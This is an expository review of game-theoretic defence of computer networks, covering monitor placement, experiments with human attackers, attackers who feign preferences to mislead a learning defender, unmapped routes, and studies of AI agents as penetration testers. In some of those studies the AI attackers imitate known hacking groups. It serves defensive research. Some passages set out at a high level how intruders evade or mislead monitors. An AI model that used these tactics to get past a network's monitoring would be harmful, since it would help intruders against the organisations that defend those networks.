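The tests used random acyclic networks of 20 to 100 nodes, with 20 data sets for each size. One method used the solution to the simpler problem as the starting point for a search on the full one. Searching the full problem directly gave results 94.4% as good on the smallest networks and 99.99% as good on the largest. A method that sampled 1,000 routes reached between 93% and 97%. All the methods took less than five minutes. The theoretical guarantee is probably uninformative for these networks, because 80% of their nodes were critical and most routes would have passed through several of them. The tests compared ways of solving the model, so they don't show whether real attackers behave as it assumes.

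One reason to doubt the model is that it counts near-duplicate routes separately. Suppose the defender's map split E into two nodes, one for each of two equivalent ways of breaking into the same machine. The intruder would have no new opportunity, but the predicted share of attacks through D would rise from 16% to 27%. Attack graphs often list several exploits for one machine, so the forecast can depend on how many nodes the analyst used to represent it.

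### Evaders who do not react

Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, assume that the evader doesn't respond to the defence at all. Their examples include bank robbers who flee without knowing where the roadblocks are, and internet traffic, which doesn't plan. The evader moves from node *i* to node *j* with a fixed probability $M_{ij}$. A monitor that catches a fraction $d_{ij}$ of those who make this move reduces the probability to $\hat M_{ij} = M_{ij}(1-d_{ij})$. If the row vector *a* gives the evader's starting probabilities, the chance of stopping the evader before the target is

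$$J = 1 - \bigl(a\,(I-\hat M)^{-1}\bigr)_T$$

The inverse equals $I + \hat M + \hat M^2 + \dots$, so it adds up walks of every length.

In the example network, suppose the intruder goes to B with probability 0.5, to C with 0.3 and to D with 0.2, wherever the monitor is. The chance of reaching T is then 0.71 with no monitor, 0.31 with a monitor on B, 0.47 with one on C and 0.39 with the even mix. Randomising cannot help against this intruder, because a mix averages the results of its placements, and at least one placement is as good as the average or better.

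Placing monitors one at a time also works much better against an intruder who doesn't react to them than against one who sees the placement. The first monitor goes on B and the second on C, which cuts the intruder's chance to 0.07. Each new monitor adds only the captures that the others would have missed. These diminishing returns guarantee that the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance of capture, the same fraction as for GRANDE. Gutfraind and colleagues also used the diminishing returns to skip most recalculations, which made the method faster by orders of magnitude.

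Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard when there are several possible evaders. In the proof, each evader passes through a given set of nodes, and stopping them all with a limited number of monitors is the same as the set cover problem. Gutfraind and colleagues left open whether the problem is hard with a single evader.

This model seems reasonable for malware that spreads by fixed rules. It is riskier to use for a human intruder, who may react to a failed login or a locked account.

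### People as attackers

Yang tested behavioural models on people playing network games, work that Yang and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2012. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They chose a route through a graph with one checkpoint, knowing the chance that it was on each link, the reward for getting through and the penalty for getting caught. Each player got 50 cents plus a cent per point, and learned the results only at the end, so that earlier rounds would not teach them how to play later ones.

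The first experiment used three graphs and 40 combinations of graph and defence, with 40 players for each combination. The quantal response model fitted best with λ = 0.34, which means that players chose a route about 1.4 times as often as one worth one point less. Simple rules of thumb sometimes predicted their choices better than this model. Players seemed to judge a route largely by one link, probably the most heavily watched one, although the thesis's wording and formula are inconsistent about which link it was.

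Yang then computed eight defences for each of 16 new games on eight graphs, again with 40 players for each combination. The quantal response defence did better on average than uniform coverage, a worst-case strategy and a strategy for a perfectly rational attacker. Two of the four defences based on rules of thumb also beat all three. The other two did worse than the strategy for a rational attacker on graphs with a single target, even though one of them came from the model that predicted players' choices best.

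Yang's games were not zero-sum. In such games, an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender, so a strategy built for a perfect attacker may do badly against an imperfect one. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake never hurts the defender more than the attacker's best choice would have.

*Beware the Soothsayer*, a later study from 2015, did use zero-sum network games. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 551 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 394 who finished and passed two checks, in which they had to avoid a route that the defender always covered. Each person played on 15 graphs against one kind of defence. The graphs had two starting points and three targets, worth 3, 5 and 8 points. About 70% of attacks on a graph used just three routes.

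Ford and colleagues asked whether the models that predicted attacks best also produced the best defences. Better prediction correlated strongly with better defence in only 22–24% of cases, depending on how they measured prediction error. In an earlier game where people chose a target instead of a route, the figure was 85–91%. The gap is partly an artefact, because the earlier game had only two models to compare. Every correlation was therefore perfect in one direction or the other, and chance alone would have given 50%, much more than in the network games. Even so, 22–24% is poor support for choosing a defence by how well its model predicts attacks.

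Reliability also doubled when the models were trained on attacks against a behavioural defence instead of a worst-case one. A worst-case strategy tends to make routes equally attractive, so people's choices among them reveal little about their preferences. The two training sets were about the same size, but the worst-case set had 50 distinct combinations of risk and reward, while the behavioural set had 86. A defender who uses the worst-case strategy may therefore collect years of data without learning much about how intruders weigh risks.

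### Volunteers and skilled intruders

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) provides the closest evidence about professionals. Its 547 participants included current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The players chose one of several targets, with no network to cross. The paper's model assumes that the attacker judges each target by a weighted sum of the chance that it is guarded, the reward and the penalty, and then chooses by quantal response. The sum makes little sense as an expected payoff, but the model fitted players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

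The experts played more rationally than the Mechanical Turk workers. The behavioural defence, with weights learned from the workers, still did significantly better against the experts than a defence that assumed perfect rationality. Its advantage over MATCH, a cautious method, was smaller against the experts than against the workers. Against the workers, it had beaten MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 games and lost in one.

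These results show that training in intelligence work doesn't make people perfectly rational in an unfamiliar game, but they don't show how a skilled intruder moves through a network. The players saw every probability and payoff and made one quick choice for a small reward. An intruder has to discover the network, but can spend weeks planning and use software to search for routes. The software may prevent the arithmetic mistakes that players make, but missing information causes other mistakes that the experiments did not test.

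The fitted weights also changed between games. When Yang enlarged the target game from 8 to 24 targets, the best weights grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3. With the old weights, the behavioural defence beat MATCH significantly in 8 of 22 games and lost in 3. With the new weights, it won in 11 and lost in 1. If the weights shift this much between two versions of the same game, a defender should not take λ from volunteers and apply it to intruders.

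### Attackers who feign a pattern

A defender could instead learn from real attacks, but the attacker may notice and mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, X and Y. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker values X at 3 and Y at 1, and gets nothing from a failed attack.

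A defender who knows these values guards X with probability 3/4 and Y with probability 1/4. Attacking either target then gains the attacker 0.75 on average. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks X, the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker instead behaves as if X were worth only 1, the defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks X and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5.

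The attacker in this example has convinced the defender that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that a lie like this is generally the attacker's best, because leading the defender back to the worst-case strategy is always optimal. The defender could have computed that strategy without learning anything.

The defender can respond by committing to a policy for using what it learns. For example, the defender could guard Y slightly less than under the learned strategy. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack Y to keep up the pretence, and would gain only 0.51. But the same change would leave the defender worse off against an honest attacker, who would switch from X to Y and cause a loss of 0.76. Gan and colleagues therefore optimise the whole policy, which includes a response to each type of attacker the defender might seem to face. Their method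 runs in polynomial time, and in simulations it significantly reduced the defender's losses from manipulation.

Their model assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception forever, because a change of behaviour would expose it. An intruder who needs to reach the target only once has less reason to be consistent. In the example network, such an intruder can go through B on every attempt while the defender plays the even mix. This does not lower the intruder's chance of success, which is 0.40 on either short route. If the defender concludes that the intruder always uses B and leaves the monitor there, the intruder can go through C and succeed with probability 0.80, so learning leaves the defender worse off than the minimax strategy would.

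Attackers can also hide routes from a defender who learns the map by watching them. Ketkov and Prokopyev study a defender who, in each round, blocks the links that seem most important among those seen so far. An attacker who always takes the shortest open route soon reveals the best links, so it can be better to take a longer route first and save those links for later. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard even for two rounds, but a simple planning method consistently did better than always taking the shortest open route on several kinds of artificial network, including when the defender's observations were noisy.

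### Limiting the cost of a wrong guess

MATCH, the cautious method in Nguyen and colleagues' target game, limits how much any mistake by the attacker can hurt the defender, without predicting which mistake the attacker will make. If a deviation lowers the attacker's payoff by some amount, it may lower the defender's by at most β times that amount. This limit is useful when payoffs are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, every strategy already satisfies it, because any deviation that lowers the attacker's payoff raises the defender's, so MATCH gives the ordinary minimax strategy.

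A defender in a zero-sum game who wants to exploit a habit needs a different limit. Suppose $\hat y$ is the predicted mix of routes and the defender is willing to let the worst case rise by at most ε above the value *v*. The defender can solve

$$\min_x \sum_s x_s\,u(s,\hat y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s x_s\,u(s,r) \le v + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every route } r$$

where *x* is still a probability distribution over placements. If the prediction doesn't depend on the defence, this is a linear program much like the original one. With quantal response, the objective becomes harder to optimise but the limits stay the same.

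The table applies this to the example network when the defender suspects that intruders always go through B.

| Chance of monitoring B, C | Intruder with the habit | Intruder who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.625, 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Every reduction for the first intruder is an equal increase for the second. Favouring B therefore helps only if more than half of intruders have the habit and the rest know the odds. Mistakes about which attacker to expect can do much more harm in other games, as Ling and colleagues showed for defences built against greedy attackers.

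A defender who faces thousands of automated attempts a month could check whether the habit is that common, and attackers are less likely to fake it in automated attacks. If the worry is one careful intrusion every few years, the defender has too few cases to tell and should keep ε at or near zero.

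## Tests against real networks, real intrusions and AI attackers

The even mix of B and C limits every intruder in the example network to a 0.40 chance of success, but only if the model describes the network correctly. In practice, sensors miss intruders, maps have gaps, and intruders may move faster than the defender assumed. The table shows how much each problem raises the intruder's chance of success. The last column gives the result for a defender who knew about the problem and chose the best mix for it.

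| Error in the model | Attacker's chance against the even mix | Attacker's chance against the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The monitor catches only 70% of intruders | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The map leaves out one short route | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| The intruder moves twice as fast | 0.85 | 0.62 |

### Sensors that miss intruders

An intruder on a short route meets the monitor half the time. If the monitor misses 30% of the intruders who pass it, the chance of success is

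$$0.80 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.52$$

The defender has misjudged the risk, but the even mix is still the best choice because the weaker sensor affects B and C equally and the long route succeeds with probability only 0.35.

With two monitors, the same error also leads to the wrong placement. If the monitors were perfect, the best strategy would be to watch each short route 77% of the time and the long route 47% of the time, and the attacker would succeed with probability 0.19. If the monitors catch only 70% of intruders, the attacker's probability of success under that strategy is 0.37. A defender who knew the monitors were this weak would concentrate more on the short routes, which are the most dangerous, watching each 90% of the time and the long route 21% of the time. This lowers the attacker's probability of success to 0.30.

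These calculations assume that sensors miss intruders at random. But a sensor may reliably catch some methods of intrusion and miss others. An intruder who knows which methods it misses can use one and succeed with probability 0.80, the same as with no monitor. A second sensor of the same kind on the same route would not help, because it would miss the same intruders.

Decoys have a similar weakness. Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* that simple decoys, which imitate particular services, are easier to build and run than realistic ones but also easier for attackers to recognise.

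### Routes missing from the map

Suppose the example network has a seventh machine, F, which is missing from the defender's map, and the route A → F → T is as fast as the routes through B and C. The defender never monitors F, so an intruder who takes that route succeeds with probability 0.80, the same as an intruder who can see where the monitor is. A defender who knew about F would monitor B, C and F with probability 1/3 each, which would limit the intruder's chance of success to 0.53. The extra route by itself raises that chance by 0.13, and the defender's not knowing about it adds another 0.27.

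Some other gaps in the map do less harm. If the map left out a step from D to B, the intruder would gain a three-step route that still passes through B. With an average of three steps before the defender's next round of work, that route would succeed with probability 0.29 against the even mix, which is worse for the intruder than the known short routes. A missing step from D straight to T would be much more serious. It would turn the long route into a two-step route that the defender never watches under the even mix, and the intruder would again succeed with probability 0.80.

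Sayed and colleagues measured this effect in a zero-sum game on a 20-node network. The defender places decoys on the links between machines, and the attacker picks a route from an entry point to a target. The attacker's reward depends on the value of the machines along the route, minus penalties for hitting decoys and for route length. They first computed the best probabilities for the defender to use when choosing decoy placements at random on the known map. They then kept those probabilities fixed and added links that only the attacker knew about, one at a time, each representing a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed).

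The attacker's expected reward was 153 without an unknown link. Adding any one of the ten most damaging links raised it to between 307 and 401, or 2 to 2.6 times as much. Some other links made no difference. The damaging ones tended to open several new routes or end close to a target.

All ten of the worst links led into just three machines. This is a reason to monitor machines instead of links where the defender can choose, since a sensor on a machine may catch intruders who arrive by an unknown link. The sensor still has to detect them, which may be difficult if they used an unknown flaw.

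The true worst case may be higher than 401. Sayed and colleagues left out direct links from an entry point to a target, because those would obviously do the most damage. Their attacker also plays the equilibrium strategy for the enlarged map, but a best response to the defender's actual draw might earn more.

They suggest several ways to prepare for unknown links. The simplest is to place an extra decoy where an unknown link would do the most harm. Another takes into account how likely each link is to exist, and minimises

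$$\sum_e P(e)\,i(e)\,\bigl(1 - y(e)\,x(e)\bigr)$$

Here *P*(*e*) is the probability that link *e* exists, *i*(*e*) is the extra reward it would give the attacker, *y*(*e*) is the probability that the attacker uses it, and *x*(*e*) is the probability that the defender puts a decoy there. Since the defender is unlikely to know *P*(*e*), a more cautious version lets an imaginary opponent choose the link that is worst for the defender.

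The defender can also prepare without an extra decoy by assigning higher values to the machines near the most damaging links and solving the game again. The new placement caught more simulated attackers than the original, although its advantage shrank as the number of decoys grew. Adding a decoy at a random location hardly helped.

Sayed and colleagues also found that defenders in their game tend to put decoys close to the targets, which fails when an unknown link lets the attacker reach a target by another route. Protecting well-connected machines further back caught attackers more often. This conflicts with the advice from Cut-The-Rope to check close to the target, but that advice is for a defender who trusts the map and does not know how far the intruder has got. A defender who is unsure of both the map and the intruder's position may have to divide the monitors between machines near the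 target and well-connected machines further back.

The main limit of the analysis, as Sayed and colleagues acknowledge, is that it considers only one unknown link at a time. The route through F needs two, one into F and one out of it. Either link alone is useless to the intruder, so their rules for discarding irrelevant links would remove both. Checking pairs of links would solve this, but 100 possible links make 4,950 pairs, each requiring a separate calculation.

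### How fast intruders move

If the intruder averages six steps before the defender's next round of work instead of three, it succeeds with probability 0.98 on an unwatched short route and 0.85 on the unwatched long route. The even mix still halves the chance on the short routes, to 0.49, but the intruder now has a better chance on the long route, which the even mix leaves unwatched. The defender does best against this intruder by watching B and C 37% of the time each and the long route 27% of the time.

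An intruder only about 10% faster than assumed would prefer the long route, though the defender would lose very little at that speed. The best spot checks on the MARA robot depended much less on the intruder's speed, so the effect of misjudging that speed varies between networks.

Kouam and Rass assume an average of two steps per inspection in their experiments. Figures from real intrusions help to judge this assumption. The security software company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began to copy data out of the network within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's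 *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

If every step took 29 minutes on average, an intruder would complete about 50 steps a day. The race formula for random inspection times then gives these results for a defender who inspects once a day on average:

| Intruder's average speed | Chance of at least two steps | Chance of at least five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps per day | 0.44 | 0.13 |
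| 50 steps per day | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The defender would have to inspect every 58 minutes, day and night, to keep such an intruder to an average of two steps per inspection. The fastest intruder would require an inspection every 54 seconds.

The comparison is rough, because breakout time covers only the first move. Later steps may take longer, especially if the target is better protected than an ordinary office machine. The average also leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine.

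Other intruders stay for months. Mandiant, which sells incident response services, reported a median dwell time of 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Dwell time measures how long detection takes, so it is a poor guide to how fast the intruder could have moved, but it does show how many chances a patient intruder gets. An intruder with a 1% chance of reaching the target each day would have a 71% chance of reaching it within 122 days.

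Both companies benefit commercially if customers believe intruders are fast or hard to detect. Their figures come from the incidents they happened to see, which may not represent intrusions in general. These figures are still better evidence of intruders' speed than a rate a researcher picked for convenience.

Mandiant's investigations also show that a different group may take over after the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median time from initial access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Hand-offs occurred in 9% of the 2025 investigations. The hand-off time matters for a defender who judges an intruder's skill or aims from the first alert, though it does not measure how quickly attackers move between machines. Mandiant warns that minor alerts can very quickly become major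 compromises.

### Periodic inspection and continuous monitoring

Rass and colleagues designed their spot checks for a defender who gets no alerts. If intruders move every half hour, people cannot inspect often enough to keep up. The defender then needs sensors that run continuously and a quick way to act on what they detect.

A slow response can make a good sensor much less useful. Suppose the sensor on B detects every intruder, but the security team takes an hour on average to respond, while the intruder needs 29 minutes on average for the last step to T. If both times vary randomly as in the race formula, the team responds first with probability 29/(29 + 60), or about 0.33. The sensor is then only as useful as one that catches a third of intruders instantly, and the attacker's chance of success against the even mix is about 0.67. If an automatic response cut the average delay to five minutes,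 that chance would fall to about 0.46.

A delay in responding also makes D a better place for a monitor than E, just as a movable decoy works better early in a route. A team that takes an hour on average responds in time to 55% of alerts at D, where the intruder has two steps left, and to 33% of alerts at E, where the intruder has one.

If the defence automatically disconnected a machine after every alarm, the roughly 1,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example would constantly interrupt legitimate work. The defender would have to reserve automatic disconnection for the clearest alarms, and so would miss more intruders.

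Periodic inspection can still help find intruders who have settled on devices without sensors, such as the edge devices in Mandiant's investigations. A scheduled manual check may be the only practical way to monitor such a device.

### Attack graphs from language models

Experts usually build attack graphs by hand. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to automate this with a system called Generative Cut-The-Rope. An AI agent first carries out a penetration test. A language model then converts the agent's log into a graph of systems, flaws and the steps between them. A program removes loops and irrelevant dead ends, connects separate starting points and solves the Cut-The-Rope game on the result.

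Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared graphs made by five language models with graphs made by hired experts for five real security exercises. The models' graphs included 70–90% of the experts' key nodes. The models took less than a minute per graph, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The graphs were small, mostly with 6 to 15 nodes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

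Whether a match of 70–90% is good enough depends on which nodes are missing. A map with five of the example network's six nodes would be an 83% match. If D or E were missing, the defender would still choose the even mix, and the 0.40 guarantee would still hold. If C were missing, the defender would never watch it, and the attacker's chance would be 0.80. The models' graphs also differed from the experts' in where they placed vulnerabilities. In two of the five exercises, the expert's graph had two vulnerable nodes and every model's graph had only one.

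The system also has no success probabilities for the steps. It scores each step on the number of messages, the amount of text and the cost the AI agent needed to reach the next vulnerable node. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score means an easy step or a hard one, though its formula gives easy steps the higher score. In one worked example, the solution limits the attacker to a 3.5% chance of success, but with inputs like these, that figure does not estimate a real intruder's chance.

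After solving the game, the system writes a short summary of the best routes and weak points and adds it to the AI agent's instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this in 44 attempts at one penetration-testing exercise:

| Guidance | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 |
| Summary from a fixed template | 3 of 15 |
| Summary by a language model | 6 of 14 |

The language model's summary seems to have helped, but the numbers are small. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 9% of the time. It is also unclear whether the game theory helped. The template summaries used the same kind of game solution and did little better than no guidance. No group received a language model's summary without a game solution, so the improvement may have come from the model's account of the situation rather than the game solution.

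### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran two attack-and-defence exercises, both rated "very easy", between teams of AI agents. Each team had an attacker and a defender, and every agent used the same language model. The table shows how often teams with guidance won and lost against teams without it. The remaining matches were ties.

| Who received guidance | First exercise | Second exercise |
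|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33% won, 43% lost | 19% won, 24% lost |
| Defender only | 57% won, 29% lost | 25% won, 15% lost |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% won, 24% lost | 14% won, 32% lost |
| Both, with one shared graph | 38% won, 33% lost | 52% won, 29% lost |

The paper's main claim, that teams with shared guidance beat unguided ones by roughly 2 to 1, comes from the second exercise. Results in the first were nearly even. The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but its percentages fit about 20. For example, the 2-to-1 result fits 11 wins and 6 losses in 21 matches. If the two teams were equally good, the guided team would do at least that well about one time in six.

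The evidence that sharing helps is stronger. In the first exercise, teams with one shared graph won 55% of their matches against teams with separate graphs and lost 15%. In the second, they won 43% and lost 14%. But the agents on these teams also shared their other information, so the benefit may not have come from the graph.

The most relevant result for a defender is that, in both exercises, defenders won more often than they lost when only they were guided. When only the attackers were guided, they lost more often than they won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that the guided attackers kept trying routes that no longer worked. If so, the guidance made them worse at adapting to the defender's changes.

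The game behind the guidance assumed two attacker steps per inspection. But the system updated the guidance about once every 80 tool uses, so the assumed speed had no clear connection to what the agents were doing. Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software and the language model used in these matches. Another author, Rass, helped invent Cut-The-Rope.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments on larger test networks. They used two cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for security exercises. One represented a company and the other a military organisation. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one from Alias Robotics, and had 30 minutes to prepare. Each experiment lasted about six hours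 in total.

The attackers compromised the company network in all ten experiments on it, taking between 2 and 12 machines. All ten experiments on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. This pattern held whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever defender was used, so the network seems to have mattered most.

The military results do not show that the defenders stopped the attack. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 cumulative hours to gain full control of a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company range. An attacker with less than six hours might therefore have failed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating themselves. An undefended control group with the same time limit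 would have shown whether the defenders made a difference, but every experiment included a defender. In the earlier work, which included undefended comparisons, AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%.

The defenders in these experiments followed a routine of strengthening machines, reviewing alerts and responding to intrusions. They did not choose what to watch by solving a game, so the results don't show whether an equilibrium placement would have done better. Alias Robotics staff are again among the authors, as are staff of the company that supplied the ranges.

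In the company network, 55–80% of the methods the attackers used matched the documented habits of the group they were imitating. This matters for defenders who try to predict an intruder's route from its identity, because such imitation may become easy. That possibility strengthens the case for using the minimax strategy against attackers who might imitate another group.

AI may also make the other errors in the example network more common. CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks and links AI to the increase in speed. Balassone and colleagues cite Google's threat researchers, who have documented a zero-day exploit developed with AI. If attackers can find unknown flaws more easily, more routes will probably be missing from defenders' maps.

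### From calculations to field trials

Most of the evidence for these models comes from calculations on attack graphs. Researchers solve the game and then compute how well an attacker does against the solution, usually under the model's own assumptions. This can show that one method finds a better placement than another or handles a larger network, but not that the assumptions are right. Sayed and colleagues run more demanding tests than most, because they give the attacker a link that the defender has not accounted for.

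Simulators add more detail. Lanier and Vorobeychik ran tests in a simulator called CyGym with up to 20,000 devices, a size at which competing methods ran out of memory or took far longer to choose an action. These tests mainly measure computing performance, and a simulated intruder can only do what the programmers allowed for.

Cyber ranges run real software, so attackers may find unplanned flaws and sensors may fail in ways that nobody modelled. But Balassone and colleagues used ranges with only about 15 to 20 machines each, and their experiments did not test a game-theoretic sensor placement. The experiments with human players tested how people choose routes in abstract games.

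None of the studies described so far reports a field trial in which an organisation used an equilibrium to place monitors in a working network and measured what happened to intruders. The randomised patrols at airports and on flights are the nearest equivalent, but they protect physical targets. A company may have run such a trial without publishing it.

One obstacle is that a trial would need more comparable intrusions than most organisations suffer. Suppose the defender wants to compare the even mix of B and C with the four-way draw, and the attacker's true chances are 0.40 and 0.60. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 95 attacks under each policy, or about 190 in total.

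Penetration testers or AI agents could attack either a copy of the network or, with permission, the real one. The defender would choose a policy at random for each attack and keep the monitor's position secret. The attackers would also need to be free to use routes missing from the defender's map, since otherwise the trial would only test the case where the map is complete.
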